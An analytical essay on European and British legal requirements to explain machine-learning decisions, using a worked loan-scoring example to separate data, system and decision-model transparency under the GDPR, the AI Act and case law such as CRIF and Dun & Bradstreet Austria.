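# Legal requirements to explain machine-learning decisions: transparency of data, system and decision model

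## Learned models and the rules on automated decisions

Banks, insurers, employers and public authorities use machine learning to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a policy, a job interview or a benefit. A machine-learning system derives a rule from records of past cases, whereas older software followed a rule written by a programmer. The people affected usually cannot see the rule, and lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have responded by imposing duties to explain.

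Some of these duties concern the data behind a decision (data transparency), some concern the system and the part it plays (system transparency), and some concern how the rule turned a person's data into a result (decision-model transparency). No statute uses all three labels together, and the division is an aid to analysis rather than settled legal doctrine.

Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) surveyed the European rules in *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* and found that the strength of the duty to explain a decision depends on who makes it and how much of it is automated. Public authorities must always give reasons, while private firms must do so only where a specific law requires it. The requirements are stricter when no human takes part in the decision.

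### From data to decision

An automated decision begins with a dataset, usually a table. Each row describes one past case, such as a borrower from five years ago. The columns hold features, which are input variables such as income or age, and another column holds the outcome the developers want to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. Bibal and colleagues illustrate this with the Adult dataset, which contains socio-demographic records and where the outcome is whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. An outcome can also be a quantity, such as the size of a fine.

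A training algorithm then adjusts numbers in a mathematical expression until the expression reproduces the known outcomes in the table as closely as possible. The result is the learned model. Developers test it on cases they kept out of training, for instance by measuring its accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. The organisation can then enter the features of a new person, whose outcome nobody yet knows, and obtain a prediction.

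A prediction is not yet a decision, because somebody still has to lay down what follows from it. Take a lender that has trained a simple scoring model on its old loans. The model has four features: monthly income, the number of missed payments, the percentage of income that goes on debt, and the years spent at the current address. The formula is

score = 300 + 0.05 × monthly income in euros − 40 × missed payments − 2 × debt-to-income percentage + 5 × years at address

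and the lender approves every application that reaches 350 or more. One applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, has one missed payment, a debt-to-income ratio of 30 per cent and two years at her address. Her score is 300 + 120 − 40 − 60 + 10 = 330, and the lender refuses her.

Her score is 20 points below the cut-off of 350. The missed payment took 40 points off her score, so without it she would have scored 370 and got the loan. Training produced the weights in the formula and the starting value of 300, but the lender chose the cut-off itself, presumably by deciding how many bad loans it could accept. With a cut-off of 325, she would have got the loan on the same model and data. A full explanation of her refusal therefore has to include the cut-off, which is easy to forget when people talk about "explaining the algorithm".

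Computer scientists use "parameters" to mean the numbers that training adjusts, but in European statutes, as Bibal and colleagues point out, the word means the features. A firm with a legal duty to disclose its "main parameters" therefore has to name inputs such as income and missed payments. An engineer who read the phrase in the technical sense would disclose the model's weights instead.

### Interpretable and black-box models

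The lender's formula is an interpretable model because a person can read the rule, follow it and redo the sum by hand. *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on the same rules, counts a model as interpretable if its mathematical expression is easy to understand, or if someone can draw it in a form that is easy to understand. A weighted sum such as the loan score meets the first condition, and a small decision tree meets the second. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions ("is the annual salary below 50,000?") in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision, so anyone can trace the path from a person's data to the result.

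A black-box model has an expression too complex to understand by reading it, and drawing it doesn't help much. Large neural networks are the usual example. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with such a network, trained on the same old loans. Its engineers could print out every weight, perhaps millions of them, but nobody could tell from the printout why the applicant got 330. To say anything about why, the engineers would have to apply a separate method after training, such as a visualisation or a simpler model that imitates the network. The result is called a post-hoc explanation.

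Complexity in this sense is separate from secrecy. A lender may keep a four-line formula as a trade secret, but anyone who sees it can interpret it, whereas a neural network can remain a black box even if anyone can download it. A law that compels disclosure therefore addresses the secrecy of the formula but does little, by itself, to make the network interpretable.

The line between the two kinds of model is not sharp either. Bibal and colleagues note that computer scientists have no formal definition of interpretability, partly because it depends on how expert the reader is. It also depends on the model's size. A weighted sum of four features is easy to follow, but most people could not follow one with several thousand, even though every step is plain arithmetic. The choice of model thus affects what an organisation can explain. Statutes also vary in how much of a model they require it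 to disclose, from a list of the main features to the whole rule.

### What the GDPR requires, and when

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the explanation duties with the widest reach in Europe. The European Union (2016) adopted it to govern the handling of personal data in every sector. Its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, and benefit the data subject, the person the data are about. In the loan example, the lender is the controller and the applicant is the data subject. The regulation consists of binding articles and of recitals, which precede the articles and give the reasons for them but are not binding by themselves.

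Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The applicant's refusal fits the first example exactly if the software alone compared 330 with 350. If a loan officer had weighed the score against the rest of her file and made up his own mind, the decision would not be solely automated.

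The right has three exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if Union or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Controllers may not base any of these decisions on specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, except under narrow conditions.

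Articles 13, 14 and 15 impose the same duty to inform, in the same words, but at different times. The controller must disclose the existence of automated decision-making covered by Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and state the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person.

| Provision | What triggers the duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
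| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person herself | At the moment of collection |
| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from somewhere else | A reasonable period, one month at most; sooner if the controller uses the data to contact her or passes them on |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | One month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests |
| Article 22(3) | A solely automated decision under the contract or consent exception | No fixed period for the safeguards themselves; one month to report on action taken on a request |

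When the applicant enters her income and address in a web form, the lender must give her the Article 13 information without being asked. If it obtains her payment history from a credit register, Article 14 applies to those data. She can make a request under Article 15 at any time, normally free of charge, and can contest a refusal under Article 22(3). Article 12 requires whatever the lender tells her to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. The lender does not have to inform her under Articles 13 and 14 if she already has the information, and Article 14 has further exceptions, for instance where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

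The articles use the same phrase, "the logic involved", for information given at different moments. When the applicant fills in the form, the lender can tell her which features count, roughly how, and that a low total means refusal, but it has no score or decision to explain yet. When she asks after the refusal, the phrase could cover how her own data produced her score of 330. The text does not make clear whether the same words can mean something general before the decision and something specific afterwards.

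Recital 71 is more explicit. It includes the three safeguards in Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". No binding article contains those words, and scholars argued for years over whether the right existed, until the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), found a right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h).

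The wording of Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, believes the proposal would mean that Article 22 was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The 2016 text remains the law until the institutions reach a deal.

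### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation, applies to a decision because it involves an AI system, whereas the GDPR applies because it involves personal data. The Act's definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both. If the lender buys the model from a specialist firm, that firm is the provider, and explaining a decision requires the firm's knowledge of how it designed and tested the model as well as the lender's knowledge of what it did with the score.

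The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, as reproduced on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and systems for pricing life and health insurance. The loan model would therefore be high-risk if it counts as an AI system. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to simplify how its rules take effect.

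### Why the law asks for explanations

"Meaningful information" is a vague phrase, and many of the other explanation duties are no more exact, so courts and regulators look to a duty's purpose to decide what it covers. Bibal and colleagues identify two purposes.

One purpose of an explanation is to let the person understand the decision and act on it. A customer whose bank tells her that her income is too low can go to a bank with other criteria, or sue if she thinks the bank relied on a criterion that the law forbids, such as race or, in some cases, gender. If the lender told the applicant with 330 points what counted, she could pay down debt and apply again, or object that the missed payment was not hers. People who deal with a public authority have fewer options, since they cannot choose another tax office, for example, so being able to challenge the decision matters more to them.

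The other purpose is to let a court or authority check that the decision was legal. A judge who does not know the criteria behind a refusal cannot tell whether any of them was illegal. Bibal and colleagues expect the requirement to have some deterrent effect even where nobody complains, because an organisation that has to disclose its criteria will find it harder, though not impossible, to hide an illegal one. They also report that the European Commission treats automated decisions more strictly than human ones because errors and biases in automated decisions can have much larger effects. For example, a bad weight in a loan-scoring formula affects everyone who applies, not just the applicants seen by one prejudiced loan officer.

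An explanation that serves the applicant well can be of little use to a judge. "You had a missed payment and your debts are high" tells the applicant what to work on, but it leaves out years at address, which added only 10 points to her score. None of the four features is itself a forbidden criterion, but recent immigrants will tend to have spent fewer years at their address. A judge who suspected indirect discrimination would want to know the weight of that feature and the refusal rates for different groups. This requires information about the whole model and many applicants, which even a good explanation of one refusal doesn't provide.

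## How explanation duties came to be divided into data, system and decision model

European policymakers first divided transparency into categories in ethics guidelines, before any AI legislation existed. They reworded these categories each time they returned to them.

### The European texts of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of outside experts, to write ethics guidelines for AI. In its draft of December 2018, the group divided transparency into technological and business-model transparency. The first meant that people with different levels of expertise could audit and understand an AI system, and the second that people knew what the system's developers and users intended. In a footnote the group added that an audit should cover the algorithm and the supply chain of the data, so technological transparency already included both.

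The draft drew comments from 511 organisations and individuals, and the group delivered a revised version in March 2019. The final guidelines, published in April, applied transparency to three things. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a page by a European research project on data protection, lists them as "the data, the system and the business models". The group seems to have split the old technological half into data and system and left business models unchanged.

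The group also broke transparency down into three practical requirements, which PANELFIT reproduces. Traceability means documenting the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the decisions. Explainability covers the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as where to use the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and how accurate it is. These requirements do not match data, system and business models one to one. For example, traceability covers both the data and the algorithms. The group came close to defining only business-model transparency, which an organisation achieves by explaining how far the system shapes its decisions, the design choices behind the system, and why it uses the system.

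The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper of 8 April, changed the wording again. The experts had wanted people to be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever a system significantly affected their lives. The Commission dropped that condition and asked for explainability in general, but only "to the extent possible". It kept the three items about role, design and purpose, and said that explaining them would ensure "not just data and system transparency, but also business model transparency". This is about as close as the EU's official texts come to the division into data, system and decision model.

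The European Commission stated that the experts' guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, but added that existing rules, such as those on safety and data protection, already reflected some of their content.

Bibal and colleagues quote the Commission's remark at the start of their survey as evidence that law and ethics define explainability imprecisely. They then concentrate on the learned model and do not use the Commission's three terms. They distinguish three views, since a law can require an explanation of the whole model, of one decision, or only of the features in that decision. They illustrate these with a small decision tree. The whole model is the complete tree. One decision is a single path through it, in which a person is not under 18 and her salary is below 50,000, so she gets a particular result. The features are just the list "age, salary", without how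 the tree combined them. For the loan model, the corresponding views are the full formula, the sum that produced 330, and the names of the four inputs. Bibal and colleagues derived these views from the statutes they surveyed, and they acknowledge that other hierarchies are possible.

The division into data, system and decision model combines the two approaches. Data and system come from the 2019 texts, and decision model comes from the attention Bibal and colleagues pay to the learned model. The earlier third term, business model, now falls under system transparency, because an organisation's reasons for using a system and the weight it gives the output concern the system's role. The combination is useful only if it helps in reading actual statutes.

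### Business models and decision models

The terms "business model" and "decision model" sound alike but mean different things. The expert group used "business model" for an organisation's reasons and choices in using AI, rather than in the everyday sense of how a company makes money. In the loan example, the decision model is the scoring formula.

Suppose the lender explained on its website that it scores all consumer loans by software because its loan officers took a week over each application and often disagreed. It also explained that it chose a simple formula over a neural network so that staff could check the results, and that officers look only at refusals that customers appeal. This would be quite good business-model transparency, but the applicant would not learn from it that missed payments count, or that hers lowered her score by 40 points.

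If the lender published the formula and the cut-off instead, she could redo the calculation, but nobody could tell from the weight of 5 points a year why the lender had included years at address in the model. A court hearing a claim of indirect discrimination would want to know the reason, because a lender can sometimes defend such a criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim.

Anyone who confuses the terms loses one of these two kinds of information. An organisation could answer a request about "the model" with a general statement of its purposes and appear to have complied. Conversely, a lawyer could mistakenly cite the phrase "business model transparency" as an official call to disclose the weights. The closest wording to such a call concerns the explainability of the decision-making process, and the European Commission qualified that wording.

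The terms overlap only on design. When the lender chose a formula over a neural network, it also determined how easily anyone could explain the decision model later. The applicant can therefore learn from a statement about design what sort of explanation to expect, though she still has to ask for the explanation itself.

### Other ways to divide explanations

Scholars and regulators have also divided explanations along other lines, usually because they were trying to answer a different question.

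In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi sort explanations by scope and timing to establish what the GDPR entitles people to. An explanation can cover how a system works in general or one specific decision, and an organisation can give it before or after the decision. Of the four combinations, they rule out explaining a specific decision before it is made. In their example, a credit-scoring company can tell a customer beforehand what types of data it uses, what the score is for and how it may affect her interest rate. After scoring her, it can also tell her which of her data it considered and how much weight they had.

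Wachter and colleagues concede an exception. If a model is simple or linear and the provider discloses it in full, people can in principle predict the rationale of a decision in advance. The loan formula is such a model. With the formula and the cut-off, the applicant could have worked out before applying that she would score 330 and be refused. The exception covers many models, since linear models are common in industry, as Bibal and colleagues note. The distinction between explanations given before a decision and those given after it therefore matters much less for interpretable models than for black boxes.

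The distinction between functionality and specific decisions also splits the learned model between the two categories. Wachter and colleagues count decision trees and criteria as functionality, together with the requirements specification, a document from the design stage. They count the weighting of features as part of a specific decision. But in the loan formula, a missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 40 points, so the weight is a general fact about the model. It becomes specific only when the lender multiplies it by one person's number of missed payments.

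Other legal scholars separate explanations centred on the model from explanations centred on the person. Model-centred explanations cover the developers' intentions, the type of model, summaries of the training data, test results and an approximate account of the model's overall logic, so they combine all three kinds of transparency. Person-centred explanations start from the applicant's own record. They might cover what change would have altered her result (400 euros more in monthly income would have lifted her to 350), which past borrowers most resembled her, or whether the model makes more mistakes with people like her. This division works well for deciding what to put in a letter to the applicant, but it is less useful for working out who has to disclose the training data.

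In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, started from what people want to know. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sets out six types of explanation, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, lists the same six:

- rationale, or why the decision came out as it did
- responsibility, or who built and manages the system and who can review a decision
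- data
- fairness
- safety and performance
- impact on the person and on society

The ICO then divides each type of explanation into a process part, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome part, about one decision. For data, the process part covers how the organisation collected and checked its training data, and the outcome part covers which of the person's own data went into the decision. Data explanations therefore correspond closely to data transparency, and rationale explanations fairly closely to decision-model transparency. Most of the other types would count as system transparency, but fairness falls under all three kinds of transparency. It includes how representative the dataset is, which features the designers chose, how the results affect different people, and whether staff know how to use the output without bias. The ICO notes that dataset fairness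 overlaps with data explanations. It does not present the six types as separate legal duties, and it accepts that a person may not need all of them. The guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended British data protection law.

Another proposal in the legal literature divides explanations into three layers, covering the system as a whole, its effects on groups, and the individual. The refusal rates that a judge would want in a discrimination case belong in the group layer.

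The table shows where two facts about the loan model would fall under each scheme. None of the schemes was written for this model, so the placements are inferences from their definitions.

| Division | A missed payment costs 40 points | Refusal rate among recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Data, system, decision model | Decision model | System, as a test result |
| Expert group's guidelines: data, system, business models | System | Outside transparency, under non-discrimination |
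| Wachter and colleagues: functionality or specific decision | Specific decision | No clear place |
| Bibal and colleagues: whole model, one decision, features | Whole model | No place |
| Model-centred or person-centred | Model-centred | Model-centred |
| ICO: six types | Rationale | Fairness |
| Layers: system, group, individual | System | Group |

The comparison is evidence against treating data, system and decision model as the natural way to divide the subject. The division has no separate category for effects on groups, which is a weakness in discrimination cases. It also needs a second distinction, between general and individual explanations, to do what the scheme of Wachter and colleagues does directly. Its advantage is that it sorts information by what an organisation has to hand over, which is how lawmakers often draft duties. For example, a French rule on algorithms in public administration,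 which Bibal and colleagues quote, separately lists the algorithm's contribution to the decision, the data and their sources, and the parameters with their weighting.

### The case for treating the duties as distinct

The argument for keeping the duties apart has three premises:

1. The duties answer different questions.
2. An organisation can meet each of them without meeting the others.
3. Different bodies tend to hold the information, and it becomes available at different times.

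If the premises hold, a statute that imposes one of the three duties does not automatically impose the other two, and anyone who wants to rely on a duty has to find it in the statute's text.

The claim about different questions is hard to dispute, since what the lender had on file, whether a loan officer had a say and how the data became 330 points are separate matters.

The claim that an organisation can meet one duty alone carries most of the weight, and the loan model offers a way to test it. Suppose training had produced a weight of 15 points for each year at the address instead of 5. The applicant's two years there would then have earned her 30 points instead of 10, for a score of

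300 + 120 − 40 − 60 + 30 = 350

and the lender would have approved the loan. Her data are exactly the same as before. Someone who knew the values of all four features could not tell which of the two formulas the lender used, or even whether she got the money. Complete disclosure of her data therefore leaves the decision model unknown.

Knowing the formula without the data is not enough either. Suppose the lender gives her the original formula and her score but not the data it holds. She believes she has never missed a payment, so she expects 370 points, but her score is 330. The 40-point difference could come from a missed payment on file, an income figure that is 800 euros too low, or a debt ratio that is 20 percentage points too high. Without the data, she cannot tell which it is and does not know what to dispute.

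She would not learn about the system from the file and the formula either. She could reproduce her score exactly and still not know whether a loan officer had looked at it, or whether anyone had tested the formula on people who had recently moved. If the lender gave her only the test report, she might learn that the model predicts repayment correctly in nine cases out of ten, but she would learn nothing about her own score of 330.

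The duties are not fully independent, because a lender cannot disclose its formula without also disclosing which kinds of data the formula uses. The lender can still withhold the values on the applicant's file and the records it used for training.

Lawmakers have sometimes separated the duties on purpose. Parcoursup is a French platform that allocates places in higher education. When Bibal and colleagues wrote, a special rule gave candidates access to the administrative documents behind a decision but forbade disclosure of the weights, to protect the secrecy of the selection panels' deliberations. The rule granted something close to data transparency but denied decision-model transparency.

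The premise about holders and times is weaker, because it depends on how an organisation works. A firm that sells a lender its model may keep the training data and even the formula to itself, so the lender sees only scores, whereas a lender that builds its own model holds everything. Timing varies less. Test results should exist before anyone applies, the applicant's data arrive with her application or from a credit register, and the lender can calculate 330 only once it has those data. But an interpretable formula can be public long before that, an exception that Wachter and colleagues concede. The first two premises are enough to show that the duties differ. Who holds the information, and when, mainly explains why a law may have to place the duties on different bodies, and why an applicant who writes only to her lender may get only part of an answer.

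### Objections to the division

One objection is that data and model are not really separate, because training derives the model from the data. Bibal and colleagues accept that regulating any stage of a model's production affects the resulting model. If the lender disclosed its old loan records, its training algorithm and every setting, an expert could probably rebuild the formula.

However, the expert would need the algorithm and its settings as well as the records. Bibal and colleagues describe a training technique called Lasso, which sets as many weights as possible to zero while keeping the model reasonably accurate. The developer decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. On the same loan records, one setting might keep years at address and another might drop it, so the records alone do not determine the model. If the model is a neural network, reproducing it would only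 give the expert a second black box.

The objection is partly right, because the formula shows that a year at the same address is worth 5 points but not why. The weight might reflect a reliable link between staying at one address and repaying, or it might be a quirk of a dataset with hardly any newcomers. A judge would have to look at the training data to find out. Some questions about the decision model therefore depend on the data, and a law that grants access only to the weights leaves them unanswered.

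The word "system" is more ambiguous. It can mean the software, the software and the staff who use it, or the whole procedure from application to appeal, and statutes do not settle which meaning applies. EU law on financial markets allows regulators to demand information about a firm's algorithmic trading and "the systems used for that trading". Bibal and colleagues read this as a requirement to make the whole model understandable, which would make it a duty of decision-model transparency despite its wording.

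The lender's cut-off is also hard to classify, because it lies outside the learned model but belongs in any full explanation of the refusal. Sorting information by the question it answers, rather than the component it describes, solves this. Questions about why the lender chose 350 and who approved it concern the system's design. The fact that 330 is less than 350 helps explain how the applicant's data led to a refusal. The same number can therefore appear under both headings. The drawback is that readers cannot tell from a statute's vocabulary alone which duty it imposes, and must work out what the recipient would learn from the information.

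Lawyers might also object that courts have little use for such a scheme because they interpret vague duties by their purpose. Regulators have not kept the categories separate either. In guidance on the GDPR, Europe's data protection authorities told controllers to convey the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to make it, as if the two were interchangeable. Bibal and colleagues point out that they differ technically, because a list of criteria doesn't show how the model combined them.

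But a judge who starts from purpose still has to decide what the lender should disclose, which depends on what the applicant wants to contest. If she denies the missed payment, she needs the data. If she thinks the lender penalises debt too heavily, she needs the weights. If she suspects that nobody read her appeal, she needs to know what the loan officers do. The objection does show that a single phrase in a statute can require several kinds of information at once. Filing each article of the GDPR under one heading would be a mistake, because the drafters did not write it with this division in mind.

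None of the three duties covers the kind of explanation lawyers want, which is a train of thought that makes the decision meaningful to the person concerned. Bibal and colleagues contrast this with what computer scientists want, which is to understand the mathematics that produced the decision. They believe the law seems to require the lawyers' kind. They describe a neural network that takes the facts of a criminal case and the charges, which a different model has chosen, and writes a passage of judicial reasoning to connect them. The passage could satisfy a reader completely without revealing anything about how the other model chose the charges.

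A decision can also be explained without being legally justified. The lender could show every step from the applicant's data to her 330 points, and a court could still hold that the lender had no right to count years at address. Researchers who map technical criteria for explanations onto legal ones therefore list justifiability alongside explainability.

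## Transparency of the data

A request for "the data" behind a loan refusal can mean three things. Input data are the values the lender entered into its formula for this applicant, such as her monthly income of 2,400 euros. Derived data are what the lender worked out about her from those values, above all the score of 330. Training data are other people's old loan records, from which the training algorithm produced the weights.

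The applicant has a right to see her input data and derived data because both are about her. She has no comparable right to the training data, unless it includes one of her past loans from the lender.

### The applicant's own data

Article 15(1) of the GDPR gives people access to the personal data a controller processes about them, and Article 15(3) adds a right to a copy. Neither right depends on how the lender made its decision, so the applicant can ask for her data even if a loan officer decided everything by hand. By contrast, the duty to explain "the logic involved" in Article 15(1)(h) is certain to apply only to solely automated decisions.

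The leading ruling on copies is *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it *CRIF*, after the credit-information agency in the case. A man had asked CRIF for his data and copies of the emails and database extracts that contained it. CRIF sent him a summary list. The Austrian data protection authority found this acceptable, so he went to court.

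The CJEU held that people are entitled to a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their data, and that a general description or a list of categories is not enough. The lender therefore has to give the applicant the figure of 2,400 euros and the missed payment, not just tell her that it holds "income and payment data". The right covers the data rather than the documents they appear in, but the controller must hand over extracts or whole documents if the person needs them to exercise her rights effectively.

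According to the CJEU, context matters most when a controller has generated data from other data, or when an empty field reveals something about the person. If the lender's record had a blank under "years at address" and the software counted it as zero, the applicant would lose 10 points, but she could not learn this from a printout that showed only an empty box.

The CJEU also counts an assessment of someone's creditworthiness or ability to pay as personal data, so the lender must disclose the score of 330 as well as the four inputs. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company refused a woman a contract because of a credit agency's assessment, but the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The CJEU said that if the agency had withheld the profile it actually made for the phone company, she could get it through her right of access. An explanation of why the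 two results differed would come under Article 15(1)(h) instead.

According to the same judgment, checking the accuracy of personal data falls under the opening words of Article 15(1), not point (h). An applicant who disputes an entry for a missed payment therefore does not have to prove that the decision to refuse her was solely automated, or argue about what "logic" means. She can ask for the entry and, if the lender got it elsewhere, for any available information about its source.

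Neither judgment settles whether derived data include the subtotals that the lender's software calculated for each feature on the way to 330, such as 120 points for income. These subtotals arguably belong in the copy, because they are also information about the applicant that the lender generated from her data. But anyone who has the inputs and the subtotals can work out every weight by division (120 / 2,400 = 0.05, for example) and the starting value of 300 by subtraction. With a formula this simple, a broad reading of data access would reveal the whole decision model.

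### What a file reveals and what it misses

The most obvious use of a file is to find mistakes, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else with the same name. Data can also go out of date between the time the lender collects them and the time it uses them. Perhaps the applicant has paid off a car loan since the lender last updated her record, and her debt ratio is now 20 per cent rather than 30. The lender should then deduct 40 points for her debts instead of 60, which would raise her score to exactly 350 and get her the loan. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The correction does not by itself reverse the refusal, so she would still have to contest the decision or apply again.

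A file may also contain information that the lender should not use in its decision, such as the applicant's ethnic origin. That is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the model used the information, since lenders hold plenty of data that never enters a score. A lender may also discriminate when the file contains no forbidden feature, because a permitted feature can act as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about a characteristic missing from the data.

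In the loan formula, years at address can stand in for recent migration. Two applicants each earn 2,400 euros a month, have one missed payment and have a debt ratio of 30 per cent. Both have 320 points before the lender counts their years at address, so they need six years at the same address to reach the required 350. One has lived in her flat for eight years and scores 360. The other moved to the country three years ago, has lived at the same address since, and scores 335, so the lender refuses him. Nobody with these finances who arrived less than six years ago could get the loan.

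In this formula, a year at the same address raises the score as much as another 100 euros of monthly income. With the same debt ratio, the newcomer would have to earn 500 euros more each month to match the score of the woman with the flat.

His file would not show any of this. It would list 3 under "years at address", which is accurate, up to date and looks harmless. If he also had the formula, he could see that newcomers get fewer points, but not how many of them the lender turns away as a result.

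The proxy is also imperfect, because people born in the country move house too and many immigrants arrived decades ago. To measure its effect, an expert could start by comparing refusal rates. If the lender refused 60 of 100 recent immigrants and 120 of 400 other applicants, the rates would be 60 and 30 per cent. Part of that gap could come from lower incomes, so the expert would compare people with similar finances, or rerun the applications without the address feature. The expert would also need records of past loans to check whether borrowers who had recently moved defaulted more often.

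### Who can see the training data

The AI Act's rules on training data mainly cover how providers must choose and prepare the data. Information about the data goes mostly to regulators. The market surveillance authorities in the table are the national regulators that enforce the Act, and notified bodies are organisations that check certain systems before they go on the market.

| Information | Who receives it | Provision of the AI Act |
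|---|---|---|
| The training, validation and testing data themselves | Market surveillance authorities | Article 74(12) |
| A description of the data in the technical documentation | National authorities and notified bodies | Article 11 and Annex IV |
| Information and documents kept under the Act | Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights | Article 77 |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Article 53(1)(d), for general-purpose models only |

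The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the standards for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also address where the data came from, how they were cleaned and labelled, what they are assumed to measure, and any biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The lender would have to decide what "years at address" is meant to measure (presumably stability) and examine whether its old loans include enough newcomers. Article 10 does not itself require the lender to tell anyone what it found.

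Annex IV, in the version on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires, where relevant, datasheets with a general description of the training data, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. A good datasheet might disclose that hardly any of the borrowers in the training data had moved recently, but these provisions give the newcomer who scored 335 no right to read it.

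A market surveillance authority can inspect the records as well as the datasheet. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, these authorities have full access to the data sets, as far as their tasks require, and must keep the information confidential. For a lender, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. The conditions for seeing source code are stricter. The authority must give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have found that tests and documents were not enough. Easier access to the data makes sense, because the training code alone would not show why an address is worth 5 points a year.

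Since July 2026, equality bodies have had to request documents through the market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation on the non-profit's website, gives the new wording of Article 77. The newcomer could take his case to an equality body, which could request the datasheet if it needed it for its work.

Only Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish information about training data. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training content, partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the other documentation duties but not this one. Blankvoort, Pandit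 and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summary should also serve data protection rights.

Providers have to follow an official template, which, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, requires them to list the websites from which they took the most data. These rules do not apply to the loan formula because it has a single purpose. If the lender used a language model to read payslips, the applicant could look up the main websites that supplied the model's data, but the list would not help her find out whether the model had misread her income.

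### Whether explanation conflicts with privacy

Someone who wants to prove discrimination may need the training data, and those data are about other people. Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, conclude that the law cannot guarantee both privacy and explanations of machine-learning decisions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only the training data can explain why a learned model gave a particular result.
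2. A claimant who suspects discrimination will demand proof that the explanation is accurate, and only the training data can provide it.
3. The training data contain information about other people, whose privacy the law protects.
4. Neither anonymised data nor an inspection behind closed doors is likely to resolve the conflict.

They add that a loan officer's involvement would not necessarily exempt the lender from this requirement, because an officer who saw the score relied indirectly on the data behind it.

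Grant and Wischik support the claim about explanation with a model that uses a customer's income to predict the profit she will bring in. Training fits a curve to past customers, and the prediction is the height of the curve at the new customer's income. They call it nonsensical to explain the prediction by reporting the curve's parameters. A sensible explanation would be that past customers with similar incomes brought in about that much profit, and a complete one might include those customers' records.

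Listing similar past cases explains the predictions of only some models. Suppose three past customers earned 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros a month and brought in profits of 0, 60 and 0 euros. The least-squares line for these points is flat at 20 euros, so it predicts a profit of 20 euros for a new customer who earns 2,000, even though the one past customer like her brought in 60. The line explains this prediction better than the similar customer does. Grant and Wischik accept that listing similar cases is not always enough, but they dismiss the parameters too quickly. The loan formula and the applicant's four inputs fully explain her 330 points. She needs the training data only if she wants to know why the formula has those weights, though a claim of discrimination may depend on that.

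The claim about proof conflates whether the lender has described its model truthfully with whether the model is good. An expert can test the description by running past applicants' data through the disclosed formula and comparing the results with the scores the lender recorded. If they match for several hundred varied applicants, the lender has almost certainly disclosed the real formula. This test requires other people's inputs and scores, but not the training data.

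In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted to make a similar check possible and thought the agency should supply a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the claimant's. As Grant and Wischik had predicted, a dispute about an explanation led to a request for other people's data, though for scores rather than training records.

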